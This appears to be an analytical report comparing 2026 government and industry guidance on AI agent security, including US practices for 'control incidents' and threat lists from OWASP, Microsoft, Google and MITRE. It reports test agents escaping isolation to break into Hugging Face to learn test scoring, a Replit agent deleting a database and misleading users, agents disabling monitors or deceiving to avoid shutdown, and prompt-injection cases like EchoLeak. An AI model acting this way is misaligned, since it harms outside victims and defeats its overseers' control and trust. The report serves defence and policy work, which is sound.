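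ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) relayed CNCERT's alert to Thai readers on 16 March and mentioned finance and energy among the sectors at risk. Relaying an alert spreads it quickly but adds no independent evidence, so the number of agencies and news sites that repeated it is a poor measure of how many computers attackers had taken over. Thailand's first notice is a better sign of separate concern, because it came out on 25 February, two weeks before CNCERT's alert.

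CSA Singapore issued its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* on 28 May 2026, along with a government case study on using the product responsibly. An advisory on a named product can be more practical than general guidance because users can change the relevant settings right away. But it goes out of date sooner, as new versions of the software are released, and it doesn't help users of rival agents with the same weaknesses.

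## US guidance on agents that act outside their limits, October 2026

Most of the agencies' advice is meant to protect an agent's owner from outsiders. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published guidance on protecting outsiders from an agent that nobody has attacked. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for companies that train and test highly capable agents.

### One document, reported in two ways

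Johnson and Townsend (2026) both report on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), but their descriptions differ enough that readers could think there were two documents. Johnson described advice to frontier AI developers on securing their test environments and bringing in independent testers. Four days later, Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* described ten practices for incidents with rogue agents. The passages that Johnson quotes appear in *Key Practices* word for word.

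CAISSI (the NIST office formerly called CAISI), CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center wrote the guidance. The NSA's announcement of 20 October also credits "others", but the guidance names only these three.

The announcement and the document also differ on who should follow the practices. The document is primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, says it especially concerns unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. NSA (2026), by contrast, urges every organisation that uses AI to adopt the practices, and considers them particularly important for people who defend military networks and defence contractors. The narrower description fits the content better, because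 a firm with a scheduling assistant has no training run to pause and usually no model weights to guard.

### The agent as intruder

Earlier documents also discussed agents that misbehave without an attacker. CAISI made them the third class of risk in its request for information, and the joint guidance has a category for behaviour. But the practical advice in these documents is mostly for cases like the hijacked email agent, in which an outsider makes the agent act against its own user. The October document addresses cases in which the agent may have read nothing hostile and may harm a company that has never used it.

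The best-known case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the test, whereas Australia's ASD had said that the models were after the solution. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The three agencies don't mention Hugging Face in their introduction, definitions or advice on preparation, where they write only of "these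 incidents".

Most organisations inspect the traffic entering their network more closely than the traffic leaving it, but a developer that tests agents for hacking skills has to watch outgoing traffic at least as closely. The agent starts inside the network, on a machine and with a login that the developer provided. If it attacks another organisation, the victim may know less about the attack than the developer that caused it, because the developer has the agent's logs.

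### What counts as a control incident

The agencies use the term "SI control incident" for what headlines call "rogue agents". They define it as an incident in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise limits set by their operator. These limits may define the task or keep people in charge of it, and they may be implicit. The agencies also define a near-miss, which presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but doesn't lead to one. An example might be an engineer discovering that a test agent has had access to real customer records for a week but hasn't used it.

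The gym booking is a difficult case under this definition. The assistant removed another customer from the waiting list without being told to, so the action was uninstructed. But it broke the gym's rule, and the definition covers limits set by the operator, meaning whoever runs the agent. The booking counts only if obeying other people's rules was one of the operator's implicit policies and losing a place in a gym class is "significant".

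The plainer definition in the NSA's announcement covers significant actions with real-world impacts outside the user's intent, and in some cases it leads to a different result. Suppose a test agent switches off a monitoring program in a sealed laboratory, and an engineer restarts the program a minute later. The document covers this because it doesn't require any effect on outsiders, but the announcement arguably doesn't because nothing happened outside the laboratory.

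A control incident also differs from a cyber security incident in that it comes from an AI system, whereas a cyber security incident targets a computer system or its data. The Hugging Face break-in was both, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without breaking into anything.

The joint guidance of May 2026 uses "rogue agent" differently, to mean a compromised agent in a group of agents that work together. The law firm Reed Smith says the guidance focuses on such groups, in which each agent has its own model, tools, permissions and memory. The danger is that the other agents keep trusting the compromised one.

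| Event | Rogue agent in the joint guidance? | Control incident in the October document? |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email hijacks one of several linked agents, which then sends the others false approvals | Yes | No, because an attacker gave the instruction |
| A test agent that nobody has tampered with breaks into another company's server | No, because nobody has compromised it | Yes |
| A criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital | No | No, because its operator gave the instruction |

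The agencies say only that prompt injections and planted backdoors are not the "primary cause" of a control incident, so an event may involve both an attack and a control incident. For example, if hidden text tells an agent to copy one file, and the agent then searches the rest of the server unprompted, the copying is a hijacking but the search may be a control incident.

The threshold is much lower than in earlier work. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, called for emergency plans for cases in which people fail to constrain a general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The lower threshold is more useful to a security team because small incidents will probably be far more common than catastrophes, and the team can learn from them.

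### Preparing for an incident

The agencies build on NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the general US guide to handling security incidents. The traditional incident response life cycle has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. The October document has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services planned to argue at NIST's workshop in May that organisations deploy AI faster than they update their response plans, according to an abstract NIST (2026) published.

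Practice 1, on technical controls, has ten parts, most of which would be familiar to any security department. The agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access its task needs, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and have a way to stop it quickly. They tie nine of the ten parts to existing security guidance. The exception is the advice to tell the agent clearly what its task covers and which limits apply. Ordinary incident response has no equivalent, because defenders can't tell malware what limits to follow. The overlap with existing guidance supports the experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) who think established security measures can largely control such agents.

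The guidance differs from an ordinary response plan mainly in not assuming that internal programs can be trusted. Companies often tolerate some sloppiness on internal systems because they trust their own staff and programs. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a weak password on an internal server may matter as much as one on the public website. They also want developers to pay particular attention to any way of copying the model's weights or running the model where nobody monitors it. An ordinary response plan protects valuable files from thieves, but it doesn't have to account for an intrusion by a model stored in those files.

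The agencies want both people and AI systems to test the controls by attacking them before anyone relies on them. They would allow AI testers only where straying beyond the agreed targets couldn't harm critical systems, since straying could itself cause a control incident.

Practice 2 covers the organisation and its people, including drills and severity criteria. The agencies list severity scoring as an area for future work, so for now developers have to devise their own scores, and companies may rate similar incidents very differently.

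The more unusual advice is to give outsiders a way to report incidents. Internet providers have long had addresses for complaints about abuse from their networks, but most companies' response plans focus on attacks against the company itself. If an AI agent escapes, its developer may first hear about it from the owner of a server the agent has entered.

The agencies also recommend independent external auditors. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use more established security firms. The criticism is reasonable for responding to break-ins, where established firms have much more experience. But such a firm may never have had to interpret why a model did something, so a developer probably needs both kinds of auditor.

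### Detecting and stopping it

Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity. Ordinary monitoring looks for signs of an outsider, such as known malware or a login from an unusual country. An agent working under its own login shows neither sign, and its normal behaviour varies from task to task. Monitoring therefore has to compare each action with the task the developer set, which is one reason to write down the limits beforehand. According to Johnson, researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer, and the monitoring was poor if nobody can give a closer estimate.

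Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors. Alarms already need protection from ordinary attackers, but AI developers have the further problem that the monitor is often another AI model. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Suppose test agents take a million actions a day, ten of which break the rules. A monitor that catches nine and wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand raises about 1,009 alarms, of which about 1,000 are false. People could check those alarms but not the million actions, so they would never see the tenth violation. Developers can estimate how much a monitor misses by planting known violations and counting how many it catches.

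Johnson says the guidance warns against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but the passage he quotes in support is about AI attackers that test the controls. Using ordinary software and human reviewers as well is still good advice, because an AI monitor could have the same weakness as the agent it monitors.

Practice 5 covers evidence. Investigators of a possible control incident need to know what happened and how to stop it, as they would after an ordinary break-in, but they also have to find out whether anyone told the agent to do what it did, because the definition of a control incident depends on that. They therefore need the exact version of the model, everything it read and every tool call it made, as well as the usual logs, though even complete records may not rule out a backdoor.

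Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) thinks existing frameworks such as NIST's incident guide don't adequately cover decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. It wants to evaluate AI systems partly by how well people can observe them. Until that is possible, a security team has to contain the agent before it knows what kind of incident it has.

Practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down the undesired activity. Unlike most victims of cyberattacks, the developer owns the intruder and can switch it off. Stopping all of the activity is harder, because it can include sub-agents and programs the agent has started elsewhere. If one of those programs is on another company's server, the developer needs that company's help to remove it, because logging in to do so itself would be a second intrusion.

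Japan AISI warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may suspend entire systems unnecessarily. According to Johnson, the agencies want AI companies to have "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or a test offline. With such a policy, an engineer who notices something overnight can halt an expensive test without first having to persuade colleagues.

### Recovering and reporting

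Recovery differs most from ordinary practice. After a conventional break-in, a company removes the intruder's access, restores clean copies of its systems and resumes work. If the company's own model caused the break-in, restoring a clean copy of the model brings back the same threat. Practice 7 is therefore to verify and strengthen the containment before the agent resumes work. Retraining the model might also help, but the developer would have to show that it had worked, which is hard because models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test.

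Johnson reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. This seems sensible, because an engineer shouldn't have to choose alone between a delay that costs the company money and an early restart that mostly endangers other people.

Three of the agencies' ten practices cover reporting. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties. In many places, companies that lose customers' data already have to notify those customers, but they know who the customers are. A developer whose agent has escaped may have to contact strangers who don't know that anything has happened. The developer may also have the best record of what the agent did on their systems, and sharing it would save them days of investigation.

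Practice 9 is to notify the government. The US is working on compulsory reporting for other incidents. A planned rule would require critical infrastructure providers to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November. Once in effect, it will mostly produce reports from victims. If an agent breaks into a power company, the company may have to report the break-in within three days, while reporting by the agent's developer would be voluntary.

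Practice 10 is to share information publicly. Companies usually disclose no more about a break-in than they have to, because the details embarrass them and may help the next attacker. The case for openness is stronger for control incidents, since developers train similar models in similar ways, and one company's near-miss may be a warning to the rest. But publication also carries an unusual risk, because a detailed account of an escape may end up in the training data of later models. Developers may therefore do better to describe the failed safeguard and the remedy than to publish a full reconstruction.

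### What the practices offer victims

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The first seven practices support this, as they are mostly about the developer's own staff and systems. The agencies did not write the document for a company in Hugging Face's position, which has to find out whose agent broke in, decide which records to demand and work out who pays for the clean-up. The practices are also voluntary, so a developer that never contacts the victim breaks no rule.

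One reasonable reply is that only developers can prevent an escape, and preventing one protects everyone it might have harmed. Another is that the channel for outside reports and the practice on affected parties both help victims directly. Victims can also use ordinary response plans, such as CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which give federal civilian agencies standard procedures for handling incidents. Closing a security hole and changing stolen passwords work the same way whether the intruder was a person or an agent.

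But these replies don't solve the problems of finding the owner and recovering the costs. The future work that NIST announced in November seems unlikely to solve them either. NIST plans to clarify responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, and to explore new resources to help developers prepare for incidents, but the victim of an escaped agent may not be a developer, deployer or user. Parnes is right about the gap, but the remedy is a second document for victims, because they can't use advice on containing a model.

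Victims may get more from the courts than from the practices themselves. A judge can hardly blame OpenAI for not following advice published three months after the break-in, but in a later case, a court could use the practices to measure reasonable care, as Wallsten and Lam predicted for NIST's voluntary standards in general.

### Attackers who use agents

CISA covers agents that criminals use in a separate alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The alert is dated 30 November 2026, but CISA emailed it to subscribers on 1 December, so some December news coverage treats it as that month's advice. It is about software, such as ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike, that uses AI agents to automate stages of an attack. These agents do what their operators tell them, so their break-ins are not control incidents.

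The alert has firmer evidence behind it than most official documents on agents. CISA says it has responded to numerous such incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. But it gives no total, so outsiders can't tell what share of all break-ins these incidents make up.

Much of CISA's advice is familiar because the tools target the same weaknesses as before. The agency recommends taking systems off the public internet where possible, installing updates promptly, dividing networks into sections and using login methods that resist phishing. Its advice on detection is more specific to automated attacks, and includes looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic.

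Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, highlights CISA's recommendation that organisations authorise containment in advance by naming the people who may carry out tested, preapproved measures during an incident. If an attacker's agent can move between servers in minutes, a defender who needs an hour to find a manager will be too late. AI developers need quick decisions for the same reason, but they can switch off their own agent, while a criminal's victim can only disconnect its own systems.

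The FBI followed on 1 December with Countershift, a six-step approach to preparing for intrusions, responding to them faster and reporting them, according to Zurier. A defender who sees a burst of activity at night may not know whether it comes from a criminal's agent or from one that escaped a developer's test. The first steps in CISA's alert suit both cases. If the agent escaped from a test, a developer that follows the October practices would then contact the victim and coordinate the response.

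## How official threat categories compare with those of OWASP and the vendors

The heading under which an organisation records an attack depends on whose list of threats it uses. Besides the official categories, there are lists from OWASP, the non-profit security community whose threats Singapore adopted; from Microsoft and Google; and from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The lists overlap a good deal but put the same attack under quite different headings. Several also draw on one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been compiled independently.

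### The lists from outside government

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) is a guide to the threats agents face and the defences against each. The first version, which OWASP dates to 17 February 2025, listed fifteen threats.

| Where the threat arises | OWASP's names |
|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation; Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors; Repudiation and Untraceability |
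| Memory | Memory Poisoning; Cascading Hallucination Attacks |
| Tools and access | Tool Misuse; Privilege Compromise; Resource Overload; Identity Spoofing and Impersonation; Unexpected RCE (remote code execution) and Code Attacks |
| People who work with the agent | Overwhelming Human in the Loop; Human Manipulation |
| Links between agents | Agent Communication Poisoning; Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems; Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems |

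In a cascading hallucination, for example, one agent mistakes a suspicious payment for a normal one, and the agents after it act on the mistake. Repudiation means nobody can establish afterwards what an agent did. OWASP leads readers through the threats with questions, such as whether the agent relies on stored memory, so a company whose agent has no memory can skip the memory threats.

In December 2025 OWASP added two threats, supply chain compromise and the abuse of protocols between agents, bringing the total to seventeen, but it left in an older passage explaining that supply chains needed no new threat. The guide also relies heavily on short scenarios, and at least one is unreliable. OWASP describes a simulation in which a military drone treated its operator's order to abort as an obstacle to the mission, but the US Air Force colonel who told that story in 2023 soon explained that it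 was a thought experiment.

The same OWASP initiative launched a shorter list that month. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten entries, numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors. At the start of December 2026, this was still the latest edition OWASP offered. The launch post says that the risks "are not theoretical", but it names an incident for only six of the ten. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides on NIST's website, gives examples of the other four (identity abuse, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures and the exploitation of users' trust) without naming a victim. Some of the named cases were demonstrations by researchers, such as the security firm Positive Security's takeover of the agent Auto-GPT.

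Microsoft's red team published its own taxonomy in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team started from failures it had found in the company's agents and then consulted colleagues across the company. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* calls the method a failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which analysts list the ways a system can fail and the effects of each failure. According to TrustThink's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems*, the taxonomy classifies each failure as affecting either safety or security, and as either new with agents or an older AI failure that agents make worse.

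Whether a threat counts as new depends on what agents are compared with. Microsoft counts indirect prompt injection, which it calls cross-domain prompt injection, as an older failure because chatbots were already vulnerable to it. CAISI counted the same attack among the "novel risks" of agents because ordinary software is not vulnerable to it. Microsoft's examples of new failures include agent injection, in which an attacker adds a malicious agent to a group, and flow manipulation, in which an attacker changes how work moves through the group, for instance to skip a check.

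Microsoft revised its taxonomy in June 2026. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (Microsoft, 2026) describes the first version as largely forward-looking. Feedbagel's *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy* reports that the update added seven failure modes, including supply chain compromise and goal hijacking, after a year of red teaming.

Google's scheme is the shortest. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names two key risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* defines a rogue action as an operation that doesn't match the user's intent, whether the model made a mistake or an attacker hid instructions in something it read. The 2025 paper's abstract gives three principles for reducing these risks: every agent should have identifiable human controllers, limited powers,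 and observable actions and plans.

The threat-modelling blog Shostack + Friends praises Google's paper for dealing crisply with what the system is and what can go wrong. Willison, the developer whose exchange on X gave the NCSC its rule about lowering an agent's privileges, also likes the two-part framing, but he complains that Google skirts around the question of untrusted input. He contrasts the paper with one on design patterns, which set the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. His complaint points to a drawback of listing only consequences, since a reader can learn both of Google's risks without learning that an email from a stranger can cause either of them.

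MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting into a system or getting data out, as MITRE's older catalogue ATT&CK does for ordinary computer attacks. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agent Threat Landscape* counts nine ATLAS techniques for agents, compared with OWASP's original 15 threats and 39 in MAESTRO, a method from the Cloud Security Alliance that examines an agent in seven layers. These totals mostly reflect how finely each list divides the subject, and Google's two risks arguably cover more than the nine ATLAS techniques.

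### The official documents against OWASP's Top 10

The table below is this report's own mapping of three official documents to OWASP's Top 10. "Full" means the document treats the risk as a threat in its own right, with a class, heading or list entry that covers it. "Partial" means the document covers only one aspect of the risk, or mentions it as an example, a question or a defence. For Singapore, the mapping uses the fifteen OWASP threats in the addendum and the addendum's controls.

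| OWASP Top 10 | US request for information | Joint guidance | Singapore's addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Full: indirect prompt injection | Full: manipulated agents, under behaviour | Full: goal manipulation |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Partial: a question about tool restrictions | Full: tool use | Full: tool misuse |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Partial: least privilege as a defence | Full: privilege risks | Full: privilege compromise, identity spoofing |
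| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Partial: models with backdoors | Full: third-party components | Partial: a control, but no listed threat |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | None | Partial: malicious scripts, in passing | Full: code attacks |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Partial: hostile data in general | Partial: memory as a way in | Full: memory poisoning |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Partial: a question about dealings between agents | Full: communication | Full: communication poisoning |
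| ASI08 Cascading Failures | None | Full: structural risks | Partial: the spread of false information |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | None | Partial: deceptive agents | Full: human manipulation |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Full: misaligned models | Full: rogue agents, misaligned goals | Full: rogue agents, misaligned behaviours |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, the joint guidance gets "full" for prompt injection because its subsection on manipulated agents covers it, which is enough under this rule. A stricter reader could mark it "partial", since prompt injection is not one of the guidance's five categories.

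CAISI's request has only two full matches with the OWASP Top 10, but this is a minor shortcoming because the request was meant to find out what the threats are. Singapore's eight full matches are weaker evidence of agreement because the fifteen threats in its addendum come from the same OWASP initiative as the Top 10. The joint guidance's seven are the most informative because the agencies wrote their own categories, though with some help from OWASP.

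A table built on OWASP's rows leaves out anything that the official documents cover but the Top 10 doesn't. Accountability, one of the joint guidance's five categories, has no row. Deliberate overloading, such as the sponge attack in the joint guidance, has no row either, although "Resource Overload" was one of OWASP's original fifteen threats. A company that used the Top 10 to check whether it had followed the joint guidance would miss both.

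### One poisoned email in every scheme

Suppose a company's agent sorts incoming email and can also open every file on the shared drive, although it doesn't need that access for the job. A stranger sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent responds by sending the stranger a folder of contracts. Every scheme except the US practices of October 2026 has a category for this theft, but the schemes categorize it differently.

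| Scheme | Where the theft belongs | What the scheme mainly sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| US request for information | Attacks through data | Cause |
| Joint guidance | Privilege risks, and also behaviour risks | The weak part of the system |
| Singapore's addendum | The abilities to open files and send email, then OWASP's threats | What the agent can do |
| OWASP's seventeen threats | Goal manipulation, tool misuse and privilege compromise | A mixture of cause and component |
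| OWASP's Top 10 | Agent Goal Hijack, with Identity and Privilege Abuse | A mixture of cause and component |
| Microsoft's taxonomy | Cross-domain prompt injection | Type of failure, and whether it is new |
| Google's scheme | Sensitive data disclosure, through a rogue action | Consequence |
| MITRE ATLAS | One entry for the hidden text, another for getting the files out | The attacker's steps |
| US practices of October 2026 | Nowhere, because an attacker gave the instruction | Whether anybody instructed the action |

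OWASP has a similar real case. Sotiropoulos illustrates goal hijacking with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise an email thread, hidden text in one message makes Copilot send out the conversation and earlier attachments.

In EchoLeak, Copilot acted with the victim's own permissions. An assistant that works for one employee and can read that employee's mail isn't over-privileged by the usual standard, so the joint guidance's privilege category fits EchoLeak less well than it fits the invented theft. CAISI's and Google's schemes put both cases in the same category. To classify an incident under the joint guidance, an analyst therefore has to know how the company had set up the agent's permissions, whereas Google's scheme only requires knowing what data left the company.

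Sorting threats by consequence is more useful early in an investigation, when the security team knows what was lost but not why. It is less useful later, when the team has to prevent a repeat. The category "sensitive data disclosure" doesn't show whether to restrict file access, filter email or retrain the model. A category such as "privilege risks" points directly to permissions, but it can also lead the team to stop investigating too soon. If the company only removes the agent's access to the shared drive, another hidden instruction can still make the agent forward email.

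The mismatch does more damage when someone adds up incidents from several companies. If thirty companies suffered this same theft in a year, ten might record it as a prompt injection, ten as a privilege failure and ten as a data disclosure. An analyst who combined their registers would see three problems with ten cases each instead of one problem with thirty, and might well decide to spend the money on something else.

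The word "rogue", which the joint guidance and the headlines already used differently, is especially confusing. Google would call emailing the contracts a rogue action because the user didn't want it. OWASP's original list, like the joint guidance, applies the term only to agents working in groups, but its Top 10 extends it to a single agent that has drifted from its purpose. A contract that requires a vendor to report "rogue agent incidents" could therefore cover this theft or exclude it, depending on which definition the lawyer used.

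### Where the lists disagree

The lists also differ in what they count as a security threat. Misbehaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with is the disputed case that appears in the most lists. CAISI gives it its own class, the six agencies and OWASP describe it, Singapore covers it through OWASP, and Google's definition of a rogue action includes accidents. But OWASP is inconsistent about it. The summary table in its guide defines misaligned and deceptive behaviours as arising "without direct malicious input", while the longer description of the same threat begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection.

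Sotiropoulos's slides also define a rogue agent inconsistently, as "compromised or malicious" on one slide and "misaligned or compromised" on another. His example fits only the second, broader definition. An agent on the coding platform Replit had not been attacked, but it invented a maintenance task, deleted a live database and then gave misleading answers about the deletion. An investigator using the first definition would waste time looking for an intruder.

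Planted backdoors get much less attention. Only CAISI gives them a separate class. OWASP's guide has covered compromised models under supply chain compromise since December 2025, and it refers readers to OWASP's list for language models on model poisoning in general. It also mentions "infectious backdoors", but those are malicious logic that one compromised agent passes to others, not behaviour hidden in a model before delivery. The agencies mention corrupted training data and "model manipulation" but don't elaborate.

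The gap probably reflects where the cases behind each list came from. An email with injected instructions leaves a visible result, such as a stolen file, and researchers can demonstrate the attack in an afternoon. A good backdoor does nothing until the person who planted it supplies the trigger, so a list based on known incidents will tend to miss it. None of the six incidents that Sotiropoulos and colleagues named at the launch of the Top 10 involved a model with a planted backdoor. This absence is weak evidence that backdoors are rare, because nobody would expect to have seen one yet.

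Some schemes list poor traceability as a threat, while others treat it only as a missing safeguard. The agencies give it its own category, and it was one of OWASP's fifteen threats. The Top 10 has no entry for it, although Sotiropoulos recommends logging as a defence and Google treats the ability to observe an agent as a principle. Leaving it out of a list of attacks is reasonable, because poor records do not steal anything by themselves, but they can be part of a fraud. In one OWASP scenario, an attacker exploits a financial system's weak logging so that unauthorised transactions are never fully recorded.

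The six agencies note that agents can act faster than humans can monitor them, but don't describe an attacker deliberately overwhelming a reviewer. OWASP does, under "Overwhelming Human in the Loop", and Singapore includes this threat because it adopted OWASP's list. CAISI mentions human approval only as a defence. The nearest entry in OWASP's Top 10, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, is about reviewers believing false explanations, which is a different weakness. Clearer explanations might help an employee who reviews one decision a day, but would do little for one who reviews 500 and may not read the explanations at all.

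OWASP's remedy is to automate low-risk decisions and save people's attention for high-risk anomalies. This works only if something other than the agent determines which decisions are low-risk, for the same reason as at the onboarding bank.

Apart from Singapore's, the official documents offer the least guidance on manipulation of users. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker poisons an assistant's memory so that it tells a finance employee that a supplier payment is safe because "policy requirements were verified", and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. CAISI's three classes cover the poisoned data but not the deception of the employee. The agencies discuss deception by an agent, for instance to avoid being shut down, but not an attacker's use of an agent to deceive its user. Google's definition also fits the example poorly, because the employee intended to make the payment when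 approving it, which makes it hard to say that the agent acted against the user's intent.

### Who borrowed from whom

Singapore's borrowing from OWASP is the easiest to trace, because its addendum reprints OWASP's fifteen threats and tags its own controls with them. Readers can therefore look up which controls address a given threat. OWASP has since expanded its list to seventeen, so the addendum's copy is out of date. It omits protocol abuse and supply chain compromise, although Singapore has controls relevant to both.

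The six agencies were less open about what they borrowed. In their advice on deployment, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend threat modelling with "up-to-date risk taxonomies" and name two, OWASP's project and MITRE ATLAS. The OWASP link leads to the project's home page, so readers must choose among the list for language models, the seventeen threats and the Top 10.

OWASP's vocabulary also appears in the agencies' own categories. These include passages on "privilege compromise", "identity spoofing" and "rogue agents" in multi-agent systems, all names or parts of names on OWASP's list. OWASP says that privilege compromise often involves inherited roles or misconfigurations, and the agencies give nearly the same explanation. Some of these are common security terms that two authors could choose independently. But the agencies also mention "communication poisoning" as a way to compromise an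 agent, and that is not a common term, so they probably consulted OWASP's list.

Ideas also moved from government to OWASP. OWASP (2024) planned to map its work on agents to NIST and MITRE ATLAS before it had published any threats. Its guide cites CAISI's January 2025 post on hijacking under two of the threats and acknowledges NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Precize among its sources. The expert board that reviewed the Top 10 included Apostol Vassilev, who leads NIST's work on attacks against AI, and two leaders of Microsoft's red team. Sotiropoulos lists NIST and the NCSC among the organisations that took part in the consultation, along with a "CSA" that could be Singapore's agency or the Cloud Security Alliance. He also wrote the implementation guide for the British government's code of practice on AI cyber security.

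Vendors have also both drawn on and contributed to other organisations' work. Microsoft worked with MITRE on the catalogue that became ATLAS. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft's taxonomy cites OWASP's threats and that a recent NVIDIA framework relies heavily on OWASP's guide to threat modelling. Singapore took its autonomy scale from NVIDIA.

It isn't improper for governments to rely on the same specialists as OWASP and the vendors. The field is young and has few of them, and the government documents would have been worse without their help. But because of this overlap, a threat's appearance on several lists may not mean that several groups identified it independently.

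Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful author lists 80% of the threats that matter and 30% of those that don't. A reader who is 50% confident that a threat matters should become about 73% confident after seeing it on one list, because the odds are now 0.8 to 0.3. If three authors who worked independently all list it, the odds become (0.8 / 0.3)³, or about 19 to 1, and the reader's confidence should rise to 95%. If two of the three copied the other, their lists add no evidence, and the reader should stay at 73%.

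Real borrowing falls somewhere between these cases. Staff at CSA Singapore presumably read OWASP's list before they adopted it and would have dropped a threat they thought absurd. They kept all fifteen, which suggests that they screened the list lightly, or perhaps that the agency valued a complete and familiar list over its own opinion of each item. Either way, Singapore's list adds only a little to the case for any single threat.

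CAISI and the Gray Swan competition measured hijacking, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on how many lists include it. The case for treating communication poisoning as a threat depends much more on the judgement of the lists' writers, who were often the same people, and OWASP's launch post names no incident of it. A security manager choosing between the two should give more weight to the measurements than to the number of documents that mention each threat.

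Microsoft's update may be better evidence than another adopted list, because it draws on a year of attacks that the company's staff carried out. Its names for the threats are not independent, since OWASP had listed goal hijacking and supply chain compromise six months earlier, with Microsoft's red team leaders among the reviewers. But if Microsoft's staff broke into agents by these routes, their attacks are new evidence that the threats are real.

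### One shared list or several

Sotiropoulos and colleagues argue for a common list, presenting the Top 10 as a "shared language" that connects to OWASP's list for language models and to a scoring system for the severity of AI vulnerabilities. Microsoft also wanted a shared vocabulary when it published its taxonomy, because it thought the existing frameworks didn't fit agents. The two groups produced separate vocabularies within ten weeks of each other, which shows how hard it is to establish a shared one, even for people who review each other's work.

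A single list would let the thirty companies that suffered the same theft combine their records. A buyer could ask five vendors how they deal with ASI01 and compare the answers, and a new employee would have to learn only one set of terms.

Some of the arguments for having several lists come from OWASP itself. In its guide, OWASP does not follow any one threat-modelling method and tells practitioners to use whichever suits their organisation, though it points out what MAESTRO adds for agents. CrowdStrike welcomed Singapore's decision to start from an agent's capabilities rather than from attacks. Tech Jacks Solutions considers OWASP, ATLAS and MAESTRO more complete together than any one of them alone, because each takes a different approach to the problem.

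Organisations that all relied on a single list could also all miss the threats it omits. If everyone had adopted the Top 10 in December 2025, poor traceability and overloaded reviewers would have disappeared from the headings that organisations check against, although OWASP had listed both ten months earlier. The four lists that leave out threats today leave out different ones, so a team that consults two of them may notice what one is missing.

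That benefit is smaller if the two lists come from the same source. A team that has already checked its system against OWASP's seventeen threats gains little from checking it against Singapore's fifteen. It would gain more from Google's two risks, because asking how each bad outcome could happen may reveal a route that nobody has named. CAISI's classes are a useful second check for a company that buys its model from someone else, because they include backdoors.

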